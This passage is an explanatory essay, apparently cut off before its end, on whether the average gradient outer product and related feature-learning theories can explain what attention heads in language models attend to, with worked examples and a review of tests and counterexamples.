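# Can theories of feature learning explain what large language models attend to?

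## What it means for a language model to attend selectively

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Most current ones are transformers, which are built around an operation called attention that lets the computation at each word use information from the words before it. Much of that earlier text has no bearing on what comes next, so a good predictor has to use it selectively. Engineers specify the attention operation exactly, but not what it should pick out. Training determines that by adjusting the network's internal numbers until its predictions improve, without anyone recording the reasons for what it picks out.

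In March 2024 Mikhail Belkin, a machine-learning theorist at UC San Diego, said that machines, like people, are good at ignoring what is unnecessary. He was speaking in *How Do Neural Networks Learn?*, the university's announcement of his group's new paper in *Science*. Large language models do this "selective paying attention", he said, but "we haven't known how they do it". He said the paper gave a mechanism for at least some of it.

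The announcement's example is a network that sorts photographs of faces by whether they show glasses. From many labelled pictures, the network learns to rely on the upper part of the face, where glasses sit, and to disregard the chin and hair. "Attention" here means that some parts of the input count more than others across a whole collection of pictures. Transformers have a component named attention, which does something more specific. The *Science* paper, *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks*, by Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole, Pandit and Belkin, included evidence from transformer language models, so the remark had some support. How much it explains depends on which kind of attention one means.

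The answer also depends on what "feature" means, and the word has no agreed formal definition. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list finding one as an open problem in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. A workable definition is a direction in the input, or in the network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output), that stands for a property the model uses, such as "wears glasses" or "is a French word". Feature learning is then the process by which a network comes to represent and weight the properties useful for its task during training. Simon and colleagues say the definition of feature learning is also much debated, but they report agreement that, at a minimum, the hidden activations for a given input have to move away from their values at the start of training. Under one way of scaling the initial weights, very wide networks can fit their training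 data while their hidden activations hardly move. Theorists call such networks "lazy".

### Inside an attention head

A transformer works on tokens, which can be whole words or smaller pieces of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). The splitting can look arbitrary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is one token with a space before it but two tokens, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. In training, the model repeatedly receives a stretch of text and has to predict the next token.

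For each token, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. This vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It starts as the token's embedding, which depends only on the token's identity, and every layer reads from it and adds a result to it. Transformers alternate attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text, with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. An attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, each in its own small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions.

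A head has four matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every prompt. Write x_i for the residual stream at position i. The head multiplies x_i by W_Q to get a query for the current token. It multiplies the stream at each available position j by W_K to get a key, and by W_V to get a value. The rest, in the standard form that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out, comes to three lines:

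score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √d

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / [sum over k ≤ i of exp(score(i, k))]

output(i) = sum over j ≤ i of weight(i, j) × W_O W_V x_j

Here d is the number of dimensions in the head's query and key. The attention score measures how well a query and a key match. The middle line is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive attention weights that sum to 1. The condition "≤ i" lets each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it, because the model has to predict the later ones.

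In the text "The rain stopped", with one token per word, a head at "stopped" might compute a score of 3 for "The", 1 for "rain" and 0 for "stopped". The exponentials of these scores are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 23.80. Dividing each by that total gives weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the score of "rain" rose to 3 and the other scores stayed the same, the exponentials would be 20.09, 20.09 and 1, and the weight on "The" would fall to 0.49. "The" would lose more than two fifths of its weight even though its key, the query and its score had not changed.

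Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to all three scores would leave every weight unchanged. An explanation of why a head put 0.84 on "The" therefore has to cover the low scores of the other two words as well as the high score of "The".

The formulas also separate a head's computation into two parts. W_Q and W_K affect the score only through the product W_Q^T W_K, which summarises the query-key circuit, the part of the head that determines where it attends. W_V and W_O affect the output only through the product W_O W_V, the output-value circuit, which determines what the head copies from an attended token and where in the stream it writes the copy. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the separation with a thought experiment in which the model runs once, all its attention weights are saved, and it runs again with those weights frozen. In the models they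 studied, the rest of the computation is then a linear function of the tokens, and all the selection is in the frozen weights.

Those were toy models, meaning small or simplified networks whose behaviour researchers can solve or fully inspect. They had at most two attention layers and no MLPs, whereas GPT-3 has 96 layers. In a one-layer toy model, the head's only input is token embeddings, so (leaving word order aside) its query-key circuit amounts to a table with a score for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries, which is too many for anyone to hold in mind, though we understand how they work. The table is not enough to describe a second layer, because the residual streams then also contain whatever the first layer's heads wrote into them.

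### Sensitivity, placement and dependence

When people call a model's attention selective, they may mean its average sensitivity, where a head places its weight, or causal dependence. These are easy to confuse, and a theory that explains one well can fail to explain another.

Average sensitivity is about which input directions change the output most, on average across a dataset, as in Belkin's glasses example. To measure it, one shifts the input very slightly in each direction, records how far the output moves, and averages over many inputs. The average gradient outer product, the central quantity in Belkin's theory, is a matrix that stores the result. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) applied it to a network that judged whether people in photographs wore lipstick. The network was right 90.79%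 of the time, and the measurement showed that its output was most sensitive to the eyes. To check this, the researchers pasted one person's lips over the lips in every test picture, which lowered accuracy by 3.66%. Replacing the eyes in the same way lowered it by 27.22%, to slightly above chance. The network was highly selective without any attention heads, though it relied more on the eyes than on the lips.

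Placement is where a head puts its weight on one particular prompt, such as the 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 in the example. It varies between prompts, heads and positions. For a text of n tokens, placement is an n-by-n table that the head computes afresh each time. Average sensitivity, for a stream of d dimensions, is a single d-by-d table for the entire dataset and contains no positions, so neither table can be worked out from the other. Like average sensitivity, the matrix W_Q^T W_K is a fixed table over directions in the stream and is the same for every prompt. A theory about averages might therefore account for that matrix, even if it could not by itself predict a single attention weight.

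A model's prediction causally depends on a token if changing or removing that token would change the prediction. The simplest test in Ferrando and colleagues' survey is to delete a token and see whether the probability of the predicted word changes. Researchers can also leave the text unchanged and alter a quantity inside the model, which is called an intervention.

A head can place most of its attention on one token while its output depends more on another, because the output also depends on the values. In "The rain stopped", suppose that the vectors the head would copy (W_O W_V x_j in the formula) have lengths of 0.05 for "The", 4 for "rain" and 1 for "stopped". Multiplied by their attention weights, these lengths become about 0.04, 0.46 and 0.04. "Rain" therefore adds roughly eleven times as much to the output as "The", even though "rain" has 11% of the attention and "The" has 84%.

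In real models, a token can receive a large attention weight and still contribute little to the output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, examined BERT, an earlier transformer trained to fill in missing words, whose heads put very large weights on a separator token that carries no content. The vectors for that token were short, and shorter where the weights were larger, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between the two. A plausible reason is that weights have to sum to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing, but it can put its weight on a token whose value is close to zero and leave the residual stream nearly unchanged. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes this as an approximate "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. The opposite also occurs, where a small weight has a large effect because the value is long. *Attention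 Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the arithmetic for a weight of 0.1 on a value of length 20, which adds twice as much as a weight of 1 on a value of length 1.

Length is not the end of it, since vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore score a token's contribution to an attention layer's output as a product of three factors:

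contribution = attention weight × (length of the value ÷ length of the output) × cosine of the angle between them

Here "the value" is again the vector after multiplication by W_O. Contributions sum to 1 over all heads and tokens, but a token that pulls against the output has a negative contribution. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, attention weight alone explained 5.5% of the variance in contribution. This figure is low largely because many heads attend heavily to the first token of the text. Without that token, attention weight explained 44.9% of the variance, and weight and angle together explained 83.4%. Attention weight is therefore a fair but incomplete guide to contribution outside the first position.

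A token that contributes to one layer's output may not affect the model's prediction, so Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested whether the two are linked. In four models of seven or eight billion parameters, they set the values of selected tokens to zero, layer by layer, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Their contribution measure was the best at identifying which tokens mattered, and the raw attention weight was the worst. They excluded the first token and others that behave like it from the main comparison, because removing them harms prediction out of proportion to their content.

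The toy arithmetic suggests one way that could happen. Setting the value of "The" to zero changes almost nothing, since it was nearly zero already. Removing "The" from the softmax redistributes its weight to the other tokens, so "rain" goes from 0.11 to 0.73, "stopped" goes from 0.04 to 0.27, and the head's output grows more than sixfold. We therefore can't say whether the output "depends on" that token until we specify what to change and what to hold fixed. Removing a short value vector can also do harm. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually shrank the first token's value in Llama, the model's predictions got steadily worse, which they attribute to the small vector's direction relative to the other tokens' value vectors.

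The attended position also may not hold the word that matters. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as the model processed a text about a trip to Zambia. At "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", the head put a weight of 0.87 on the word "a" in an unrelated phrase about having had a real laugh. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambia-related features into the residual stream at that position, and the later head was responding to those features. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight on "a" to 0.08.

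Average sensitivity can also mislead about a single prompt because it can hide large effects that are rare. A direction that represents "Zambian" may have almost no effect on average across a billion sentences of ordinary text, but still determine the prediction in the few about Zambia.

### How the weights arose, and why a head attends here

Even once "attend selectively" is defined, asking how a model does it can mean two things. The learning question is how training produced an attention head's matrices. The run-time question is why the trained head attends where it does on a given prompt.

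Simon and colleagues observe that interpretability researchers have mostly described the mechanisms in trained networks, which leaves much room for work on how and why those mechanisms form. They compare the study of learning to physics and interpretability to biology, and they want researchers in the two fields to work together. They acknowledge that theories of learning deal mainly with coarse statistics and that it will take considerable time to extend their explanations to large language models.

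An example from *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) shows the run-time question clearly. Claude 3.5 Haiku is given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and continues with "Sally". An earlier method from the same laboratory, Anthropic, froze the attention weights and traced influence through them. It showed that the model produced "Sally" because it had attended to "Sally". The team itself concluded that this explains nothing useful. It leaves out why the head attended to that token rather than another.

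Kamath and colleagues use the score formula to explain attention through features. A score multiplies a vector from the query's position by a vector from the key's position, so if each residual stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, and they can look for the pairs that make it large. They split up the streams with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of a layer's heads, which helps show what a head moves, but explaining why it attends somewhere requires the features that enter the query and the key. Even those features account for scores rather than weights. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly explain the competition between positions, and that finding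 out why the other tokens received less attention requires manual inspection.

Researchers in the area consider the run-time question open. A 2025 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability work, called understanding why models attend where they do "the core remaining problem" for attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, a 2026 conference paper, presents its own method but begins by saying that the tools are lacking.

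A theory of how a head learned its matrices would not automatically explain what the head attends to in a given text. Even if the theory derived W_Q^T W_K perfectly from the training text, computing the attention weights at "stopped" would still require the residual streams for "The", "rain" and "stopped", which beyond the first layer include what earlier layers added. Similarly, the Zambia head's own matrices don't show how the word "a" came to carry a feature for Zambia. Conversely, a list of the feature pairs that made a head attend to "Sally" takes the matrices as given, so it doesn't show how training produced them or whether a second training run would produce the same ones.

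Belkin's mechanism is an answer to the learning question, and the kind of selectivity it describes most directly is average sensitivity. To explain a transformer's attention, the theory would first have to hold for the query-key circuit, and someone would then have to work out what it implies for an attention head on a particular prompt.

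## The average gradient outer product as a theory of feature learning

Belkin's group proposed that a trained layer amplifies the directions of its input that most affect the network's output. Their theory relates two matrices, one computed from the layer's weights and one from the network's sensitivity to that input.

A layer's neural feature matrix is W^T W, where W is the layer's weight matrix. For an input h, the squared length of the output Wh is h^T W^T W h, so the matrix gives how strongly the layer amplifies each direction. In the first layer of a face classifier, the matrix's diagonal has one number per pixel, and plotting them as an image shows which parts of the face the layer responds to.

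To compute the average gradient outer product (AGOP), take the gradient of the network's output with respect to h on each training example. The gradient lists how fast the output changes as each coordinate of h increases. Multiply it by its own transpose, which gives a square matrix, and average these matrices over the examples. If a layer has two inputs, and the gradient is (3, 0) on one example and (1, 2) on another, the calculation is:

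½ × ( [9 0; 0 0] + [1 2; 2 4] ) = [5 1; 1 2]

The diagonal entries, 5 and 2, are the average squared slopes for the two coordinates, so the output is more sensitive to the first.

In 2022 Radhakrishnan and colleagues conjectured that the two matrices are proportional in a trained network. They called this the deep neural feature ansatz, an ansatz being an educated guess at the form of an answer. Later papers usually allow a power s:

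W^T W ∝ (AGOP)^s

Raising a matrix like this to a power s keeps its eigenvectors (its principal directions) and raises each eigenvalue (the strength of that direction) to the same power. The 2022 paper used s = 1, while most later tests use s = 1/2.

The matrices must agree to some extent, because the network's output depends on h only through Wh. If W discards a direction, moving h along it can't change the output. Training increases this agreement. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the network's error, strengthens a layer's response to input directions that are present when the network is wrong and changing the layer's output would help. The network's output then becomes more sensitive to those directions.

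Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved the simplest case, in which the first layer's weights W start at zero and the network trains on a single example x. Each update to W is a column vector times x^T, so W^T W is a multiple of xx^T. The gradient of the output with respect to the input is a multiple of x, so its outer product is also a multiple of xx^T, and the two matrices are proportional. If the weights start at random values instead, W^T W also contains terms from those values, and the proportionality is no longer exact.

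Their most general theorem covers deep networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. It supports the theory less than its generality suggests, because it assumes that the later layers are random and infinitely wide and allows the first layer to have any weights. The equality would therefore hold even if the first layer had learned nothing.

### The exponent in linear networks

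A network without nonlinear units shows where the power comes from. Suppose that a two-layer network computes W_2 W_1 x and has to learn the target diag(4, 1), which multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and leaves the second alone. One solution splits the work equally, with both W_1 and W_2 equal to diag(2, 1). Then:

W_1^T W_1 = diag(4, 1)

AGOP = diag(4, 1)^T diag(4, 1) = diag(16, 1)

(AGOP)^(1/2) = diag(4, 1)

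The match is exact with s = 1/2, but with s = 1 the ansatz predicts that the layer favours the first coordinate by 16 to 1, when the true ratio is 4 to 1. This error would barely affect the usual measures of agreement. For example, the cosine similarity between diag(4, 1) and diag(16, 1) is 0.98, on a scale where proportional matrices score 1 and unrelated ones score 0.

Other weights give the same function. If W_1 is the identity and W_2 is diag(4, 1), the AGOP is still diag(16, 1), but W_1^T W_1 is the identity, which is not proportional to any positive power of the AGOP. Whether the ansatz holds therefore depends on the function the network learns and on how training splits that function between layers.

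The equal split is called balanced, meaning that W_1 W_1^T = W_2^T W_2. In the limit of very small steps, gradient descent keeps the difference between these two products constant, so a network that starts balanced stays balanced. Weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, makes the difference shrink exponentially from any starting point. The equal split also has the smallest penalty. For example, to multiply by 4, the squares of the factors 2 and 2 sum to 8, while those of 4 and 1 sum to 17.

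With three balanced layers, each has to multiply the first coordinate by only the cube root of 4, about 1.59, so W_1^T W_1 is about diag(2.52, 1). The AGOP is still diag(16, 1), because the function hasn't changed, and now it is the cube root that matches. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved this for any balanced linear network with L layers. They begin by writing out the AGOP:

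AGOP = W_1^T … W_(L−1)^T (W_L^T W_L) W_(L−1) … W_1

Because the weights are balanced, the bracket equals W_(L−1) W_(L−1)^T, so the middle of the product becomes (W_(L−1)^T W_(L−1))^2. Repeating this substitution for each earlier layer gives (W_1^T W_1)^L, so the exponent is 1/L.

They also proved that weight decay brings an unbalanced linear network to the same relation over time. In an experiment with a five-layer linear network that started unbalanced, the cosine similarity between W_1^T W_1 and the fifth root of the AGOP rose from 0.915 before training to 1.000 after it. The result held approximately for several practical versions of gradient descent, though deeper networks took longer to align. Because the similarity was already 0.915 before the network had learned anything, a high value alone is not evidence of learning.

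The exponent is therefore not a universal constant, at least in linear networks. The proof doesn't give an exponent for transformers, which have nonlinear units and residual connections.

### Tests on faces and tables

The first tests used fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer receives every output of the layer before. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained some of them on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, to detect a five o'clock shadow, a necktie, a smile or rosy cheeks. In the first layer, the correlation between the neural feature matrix and the AGOP ranged from 0.970 to 0.998 across the four tasks. The strongest directions in the two matrices looked the same when drawn as pictures.

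The broader test covered 121 classification tasks on tabular data, using networks with five hidden layers, and found a median correlation above 0.85. To reduce the influence of the random starting weights, the researchers started the first layer near zero and subtracted each layer's initial weights before computing W^T W. The correlation therefore describes how training changed the weights rather than the final weights. In a smaller network trained to detect rosy cheeks, the correlation was 0.99 in the first layer but only above 0.78 in the later ones.

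Such correlations need to be compared with the correlation expected from unrelated matrices. In *Feature learning as alignment*, Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024) rewrote the AGOP as W^T K W, where K is the average gradient outer product taken at the layer's output instead of its input. Because W appears in both of the matrices being compared, they would resemble each other even if K were unrelated to W. On an artificial task with a few relevant coordinates, the correlation was 0.93 for the trained network and 0.53 when the researchers replaced K with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random directions. Training had therefore produced real alignment, but a fair baseline was well above zero.

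For the lipstick classifier in the previous section, the researchers used the AGOP's diagonal to choose which pixels around the eyes to replace. The large loss of accuracy that followed supports the AGOP as a measure of what the network depends on. This could be true even if the AGOP didn't match the weights.

Another experiment tracked a network's features as it learned to tell airplanes from trucks. Every picture had a small star in the corner whose colour showed which of the two it was. The training set had only 500 airplanes and 53 trucks. The network soon classified nearly all of its training pictures correctly, but its accuracy on new pictures was about 80%. With further training, both the AGOP and the first layer's weights came to emphasise the star, and accuracy on new pictures rose to 99.38%. Researchers call such a late jump in test accuracy "grokking".

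The useful pixels were in the same place in every picture in this experiment, and in roughly the same place in the face photographs, which suits a measure that averages over a dataset. The group's later *Science* paper extended the tests to other architectures, including the language model GPT-2.

### Recursive Feature Machines

If the AGOP captures how networks learn features, it might also help a model that doesn't normally learn features to do so. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tried this with kernel machines, which predict from a weighted sum of the similarities between a new input and every training example. The formula for similarity, the kernel, is normally fixed in advance, so the machine can't learn that some coordinates matter more than others.

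Their Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) puts an adjustable matrix M into the kernel:

similarity(x, z) = exp(−γ × √[(x − z)^T M (x − z)])

Here γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The procedure is:

1. Set M to the identity, so that all directions count equally.
2. Fit the kernel machine to the training data using the current M.
3. Compute the AGOP of the fitted machine over the training examples.
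4. Replace M with that AGOP and return to step 2, for a chosen number of rounds.

If step 3 yields diag(16, 1), two examples that differ by 1 only in the first coordinate are now 4 apart, while two that differ by 1 only in the second are still 1 apart. In the next round, the machine treats examples as similar mainly when their first coordinates are close.

It isn't obvious that this loop should work, because the first fit uses no learned features and may be poor. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) offers an explanation for targets that depend on only a few directions of the input. The first fit captures mainly the simplest part of such a target, but under the paper's conditions the fit's AGOP already identifies the relevant directions. The update then amplifies those directions and leaves the others nearly unchanged.

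On the 121 tabular tasks, RFMs averaged 85.37% accuracy, compared with 83.76% for the same kernel without feature learning and 79.37% for neural networks. The RFMs took 40 minutes to train and the networks took five hours. On 12 CelebA tasks, the strongest direction in M had a correlation above 0.99 with the strongest direction in the first layer of a trained network. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) showed that RFMs also grok, reproducing without a neural network the delayed jump in accuracy on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face.

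These results show that the AGOP is a good enough guide for learning useful features, even in a model without neurons or backpropagation (the usual method of computing weight updates in a network). They are weaker evidence about what happens in networks, because gradient descent never computes an AGOP, and two procedures can learn the same features in different ways. The higher accuracy on tables is, if anything, a sign that RFMs and networks differ. The 2022 version also learns features only of the raw input, so it can't reproduce the features a deep network builds in its later layers. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) presents a modified RFM intended to close another gap with neural networks, on mathematical tasks with corrupted data.

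The ansatz is also circular, because computing a network's AGOP requires the trained network, whose weights the ansatz is meant to explain. The RFM avoids this only by iterating. A theory that predicted features from the data alone would need a different starting point, and *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) starts from the labels. For each layer, its method averages yzz^T over the training examples, where y is the label and z is the layer's input, and keeps the strongest directions of the result. The paper derives this rule from a simplified form of training in which the weights start very small and the layers learn one after another. On a task of separating animals from vehicles, the rule could match the early performance of networks trained layer by layer. Its derivation applies to the beginning of training, so it doesn't replace the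 ansatz as a description of finished networks.

### Why the matrices agree

Beaglehole and colleagues looked for the cause of the agreement between W^T W and the AGOP in the first moments of training. They separated the change in a layer's weights from the initial weights and worked out how that change contributes to each matrix. The two contributions start growing by nearly the same formula, except that the AGOP's has an extra factor, a matrix that compares the network's gradients on different examples. When this factor barely changes the directions, the two matrices grow in similar directions. If the initial weights are large, the change is too small to dominate, so W^T W stays close to the identity and the ansatz does not come to hold. They also constructed datasets on which the extra factor did change the directions, and the early agreement on those datasets was low.

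Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, a paper that Belkin co-wrote, started from the end of training instead. Suppose that the training objective is the average loss over n examples plus a weight-decay penalty of (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights. When training has settled, a small change in W no longer alters the objective, so its gradient with respect to W is zero:

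λW + (1/n) × sum over i of (∂ℓ_i / ∂(W h_i)) h_i^T = 0

Here h_i is the layer's input on example i and ℓ_i is the loss on it. The next step is to multiply from the left by W^T. By the chain rule, W^T times the gradient at the layer's output is the gradient at its input, written ∇ℓ_i. Rearranging gives the Features at Convergence Theorem, or FACT:

W^T W = −(1/(nλ)) × sum over i of (∇ℓ_i) h_i^T

The smallest possible case has one weight w, one example with input 1 and target 1, a loss of ½(w − 1)², and weight decay λ = 0.1. Training settles at w = 1/1.1 ≈ 0.909 because weight decay keeps w slightly below 1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is (w − 1) × w ≈ −0.0826. Dividing by −λ gives 0.826, which is w², so the small error left by weight decay is enough to recover the size of the weight.

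Unlike the ansatz, the theorem gives an equation rather than a proportionality, and it has no exponent to choose. It uses the gradient of the loss where the AGOP uses the gradient of the output. A later version of *FACT*, by Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, compared both with the first-layer weights of trained networks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the theorem's matrix had a correlation of 0.999 with W^T W, and the square root of the AGOP had 0.909. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the correlations were 0.896 and 0.722 with the same weight decay. The AGOP did slightly better only when the networks were trained on just 1,000 digits, with 0.899 against 0.890. The comparison slightly disadvantages the ansatz, because it fixed the exponent at 1/2 for networks with more than two layers.

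The theorem is accurate, but it restates the condition that training has settled, so it holds at every point where training has settled, including useless ones. For example, a two-layer linear network whose weights are all zero satisfies it because both sides of the equation are zero. A match with the theorem's matrix therefore confirms that the layer has settled, but doesn't show why it settled on those features rather than others.

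The theorem also explains little about how features form. In the networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the theorem's matrix and the weights stayed low for most of training, then rose sharply near the end. The AGOP is more useful in the middle of training, when there is the most for a theory of learning to explain.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues also used the theorem to investigate why the ansatz usually works. For a common family of kernel machines, they wrote the AGOP and a version of the theorem's matrix as sums over pairs of training examples. The sums differ only in one factor per term, which in both sums measures how similar the two examples are. On addition modulo 61, the two factors were close to proportional, and a linear fit explained 98.7% of the variance.

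They then built an RFM that updates M with the theorem's matrix instead of the AGOP. Over 120 tabular datasets, its accuracy averaged 85.22%, compared with 85.10% for the AGOP version and 83.71% for the kernel without feature learning. Both versions grokked modular addition. The original RFM's success is therefore not specific to the AGOP, and isn't enough to show that networks follow the AGOP rather than something correlated with it.

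### Where the ansatz fails

Boix-Adsera and colleagues also built a case in which the two matrices come apart. The network has one hidden layer whose units square their inputs, and the target is:

y = 0.02 × x_1 x_2 + x_3 x_4

Almost every training input is (1, 1, 0, 0). About one in 100,000 is drawn at random, with each coordinate equal to 0, 1 or 2. On the common input, changing x_3 or x_4 alone has no effect because the other is zero. The gradient there is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), so the AGOP is concentrated on the first two coordinates.

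The weights must also produce the right output on rare inputs. The coefficient of x_3 x_4 is fifty times that of x_1 x_2, so the network that computes the target with the smallest weights puts most of its weight on the last two coordinates. After a million training steps, the theorem's matrix had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with W^T W, while the AGOP's was below 0.068. The researchers also proved that changing the exponent doesn't fix the ansatz, since for any fixed power some version of this task makes the similarity arbitrarily small.

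The data are contrived, but the failure has the same cause as in the "Zambian" example in the previous section. A layer's weights can reflect rare inputs that barely affect the AGOP.

Tansley and colleagues found a milder failure that needs no rare inputs. Their target adds the positive parts of two coordinates, and a network with two ReLU units computes it exactly, one unit per coordinate. W^T W is then the identity. The inputs fall equally often in each of the four combinations of signs, and both units are active in a quarter of cases, so the AGOP has off-diagonal entries:

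AGOP = ¼ × [2 1; 1 2]

No positive power of this matrix is proportional to the identity, so the ansatz is false here for every exponent, even though the network is perfect. Yet the cosine similarity between the identity and the AGOP's square root is 0.97, so correlations as high as those on CelebA can occur even when the exact relation is false. The ansatz holds approximately in this example, but not in the one with rare inputs.

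A wider network can satisfy the ansatz on the same target. Tansley and colleagues added a third unit that receives both coordinates but does not affect the output, and W^T W became [2 1; 1 2]. Weight decay would tend to remove such a unit, since the unit adds to the penalty without reducing the error.

How training updates the weights may matter too. Kumar (2026), in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, studied Muon, an optimiser that rescales each update to take equal-sized steps in all of its directions. He trained small networks to imitate a "teacher" network whose output depended on only a few input directions. The AGOP could align with those directions without the weights becoming concentrated on them. As Kumar points out, this doesn't by itself contradict a relation between the weights and the network's own AGOP. A fractional power of the AGOP, for instance,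 makes the strengths of different directions more equal. But it does mean that even when the AGOP picks out the right directions, they may be less prominent in the weights.

Several researchers now treat the ansatz as one of a family of relations. In *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024) propose six alignments between a layer's activations, weights and gradients, and power laws that appear where these alignments break down. They suggest that the ansatz could fit within this scheme, which would explain it as a result of the balance between gradient noise and the penalty on the weights.

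The Features at Convergence Theorem makes the fewest assumptions about architecture of these accounts. Its only architectural condition is that the network multiplies activations by the weight matrix W, as attention heads do with their query and key matrices. The theorem also requires weight decay, which developers often use to train language models, but it holds exactly only for a matrix that has converged.

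## Whether the ansatz reaches the attention layers of language models

The evidence for the ansatz in language models begins with GPT-2, which Belkin's group examined for its March 2024 *Science* paper. In its announcement, UC San Diego described the AGOP as a formula for how networks such as GPT-2 learn features. In an October 2024 talk, *How do neural networks learn features from data?*, Radhakrishnan reported that the AGOP captures features in large language models as well as in image networks. Boix-Adsera and colleagues cite the *Science* paper as having validated the ansatz on transformers. None of these accounts specifies which weight matrices were tested, what text was used or what the correlations were, so it is unclear from them whether the tests included the query and key matrices.

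GPT-2's MLPs work on one position at a time, so a high correlation for their matrices would be evidence about feature learning in a language model, but not about how the model selects which tokens to attend to. We can still judge how much the theory could explain by assuming the most favourable result, that the ansatz holds exactly for every query and key matrix.

### Which directions a head reads, and how it pairs them

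GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, a residual stream of 768 dimensions, and queries and keys of 64 dimensions, according to *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024). A head's query matrix W_Q maps 768 numbers to 64, so its queries depend on at most 64 independent directions in the stream. The neural feature matrix W_Q^T W_Q shows which directions affect the queries and how strongly. W_K^T W_K does the same for the keys. For example, if W_K maps the direction for "is a French word" to zero, the head can't use that direction to pick out French words.

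If the AGOP were computed at the residual stream in the ordinary way, a layer's queries, keys and values would share one AGOP, and the ansatz would require their neural feature matrices to be proportional to powers of it. Boix-Adsera and colleagues avoid this by defining the AGOP so that only the input to one weight matrix varies, while the inputs to the others stay fixed. W_Q and W_K then have separate AGOPs, and the ansatz makes a separate prediction for each.

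What these predictions leave out is how the head matches queries with keys. Suppose that the residual stream has two coordinates and that French words have the vector (1, 0) and English words (0, 1). Two heads both have the identity as their key matrix, but their query matrices differ:

Head A: W_Q = [1 0; 0 1]

Head B: W_Q = [0 1; 1 0]

Head B swaps the two coordinates. W_Q^T W_Q and W_K^T W_K are the identity in both heads, so the heads have the same neural feature matrices. Suppose the current word is French and each head divides its attention between one French word and one English word. Head A's query is (1, 0), which matches the French word, and Head B's is (0, 1), which matches the English word. After division by √2 and the softmax, Head A puts a weight of 0.67 on the French word and 0.33 on the English word, and Head B does the reverse. If we multiply both query matrices by ten, the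 weights become 0.999 and 0.001, still in opposite directions, and the two heads still have the same neural feature matrices as each other.

The same thing happens in larger heads. Let R be any rotation or reflection of the 64-dimensional space in which queries and keys meet, so that R^T R is the identity. Replacing W_Q with R W_Q gives:

(R W_Q)^T (R W_Q) = W_Q^T R^T R W_Q = W_Q^T W_Q

(R W_Q)^T W_K = W_Q^T R^T W_K

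The rotation leaves the neural feature matrix unchanged but alters the query-key circuit. A rotation in 64 dimensions has 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 independent angles, so someone who knew only the two neural feature matrices of a GPT-2 head, even exactly, would still lack up to 2,016 numbers that determine where it attends. This omission matters less in the glasses classifier, where knowing which pixels the first layer uses already answers most of the question.

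Boix-Adsera and colleagues derive a counterpart to their convergence theorem that could recover part of the missing rotation. It gives W W^T, which describes a matrix's output directions rather than its input directions. If the matrix amplifies each of its directions by a different amount, W^T W and W W^T together determine W except for a plus or minus sign on each direction. These signs can change which tokens attend to each other. For example, the query matrices diag(2, 1) and diag(2, −1) both give diag(4, 1) for both products. With the identity as the key matrix, sharing the second feature raises the attention between two tokens under the first query matrix and lowers it under the second.

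GPT-2 also adds a constant vector to each query and each key, which the neural feature matrices omit. The query's constant can raise the scores of some tokens whatever the current word is, because its contribution to each score depends only on the key. The key's constant does not affect the attention weights, because it shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount.

### Gradients taken at both positions

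A defender of the theory could reply that the directions a head reads are part of the explanation, and that the rest might come from gradients that involve the query's position and the key's position together. This reply has some mathematics behind it. We can ask how the loss changes as the product W_Q^T W_K changes:

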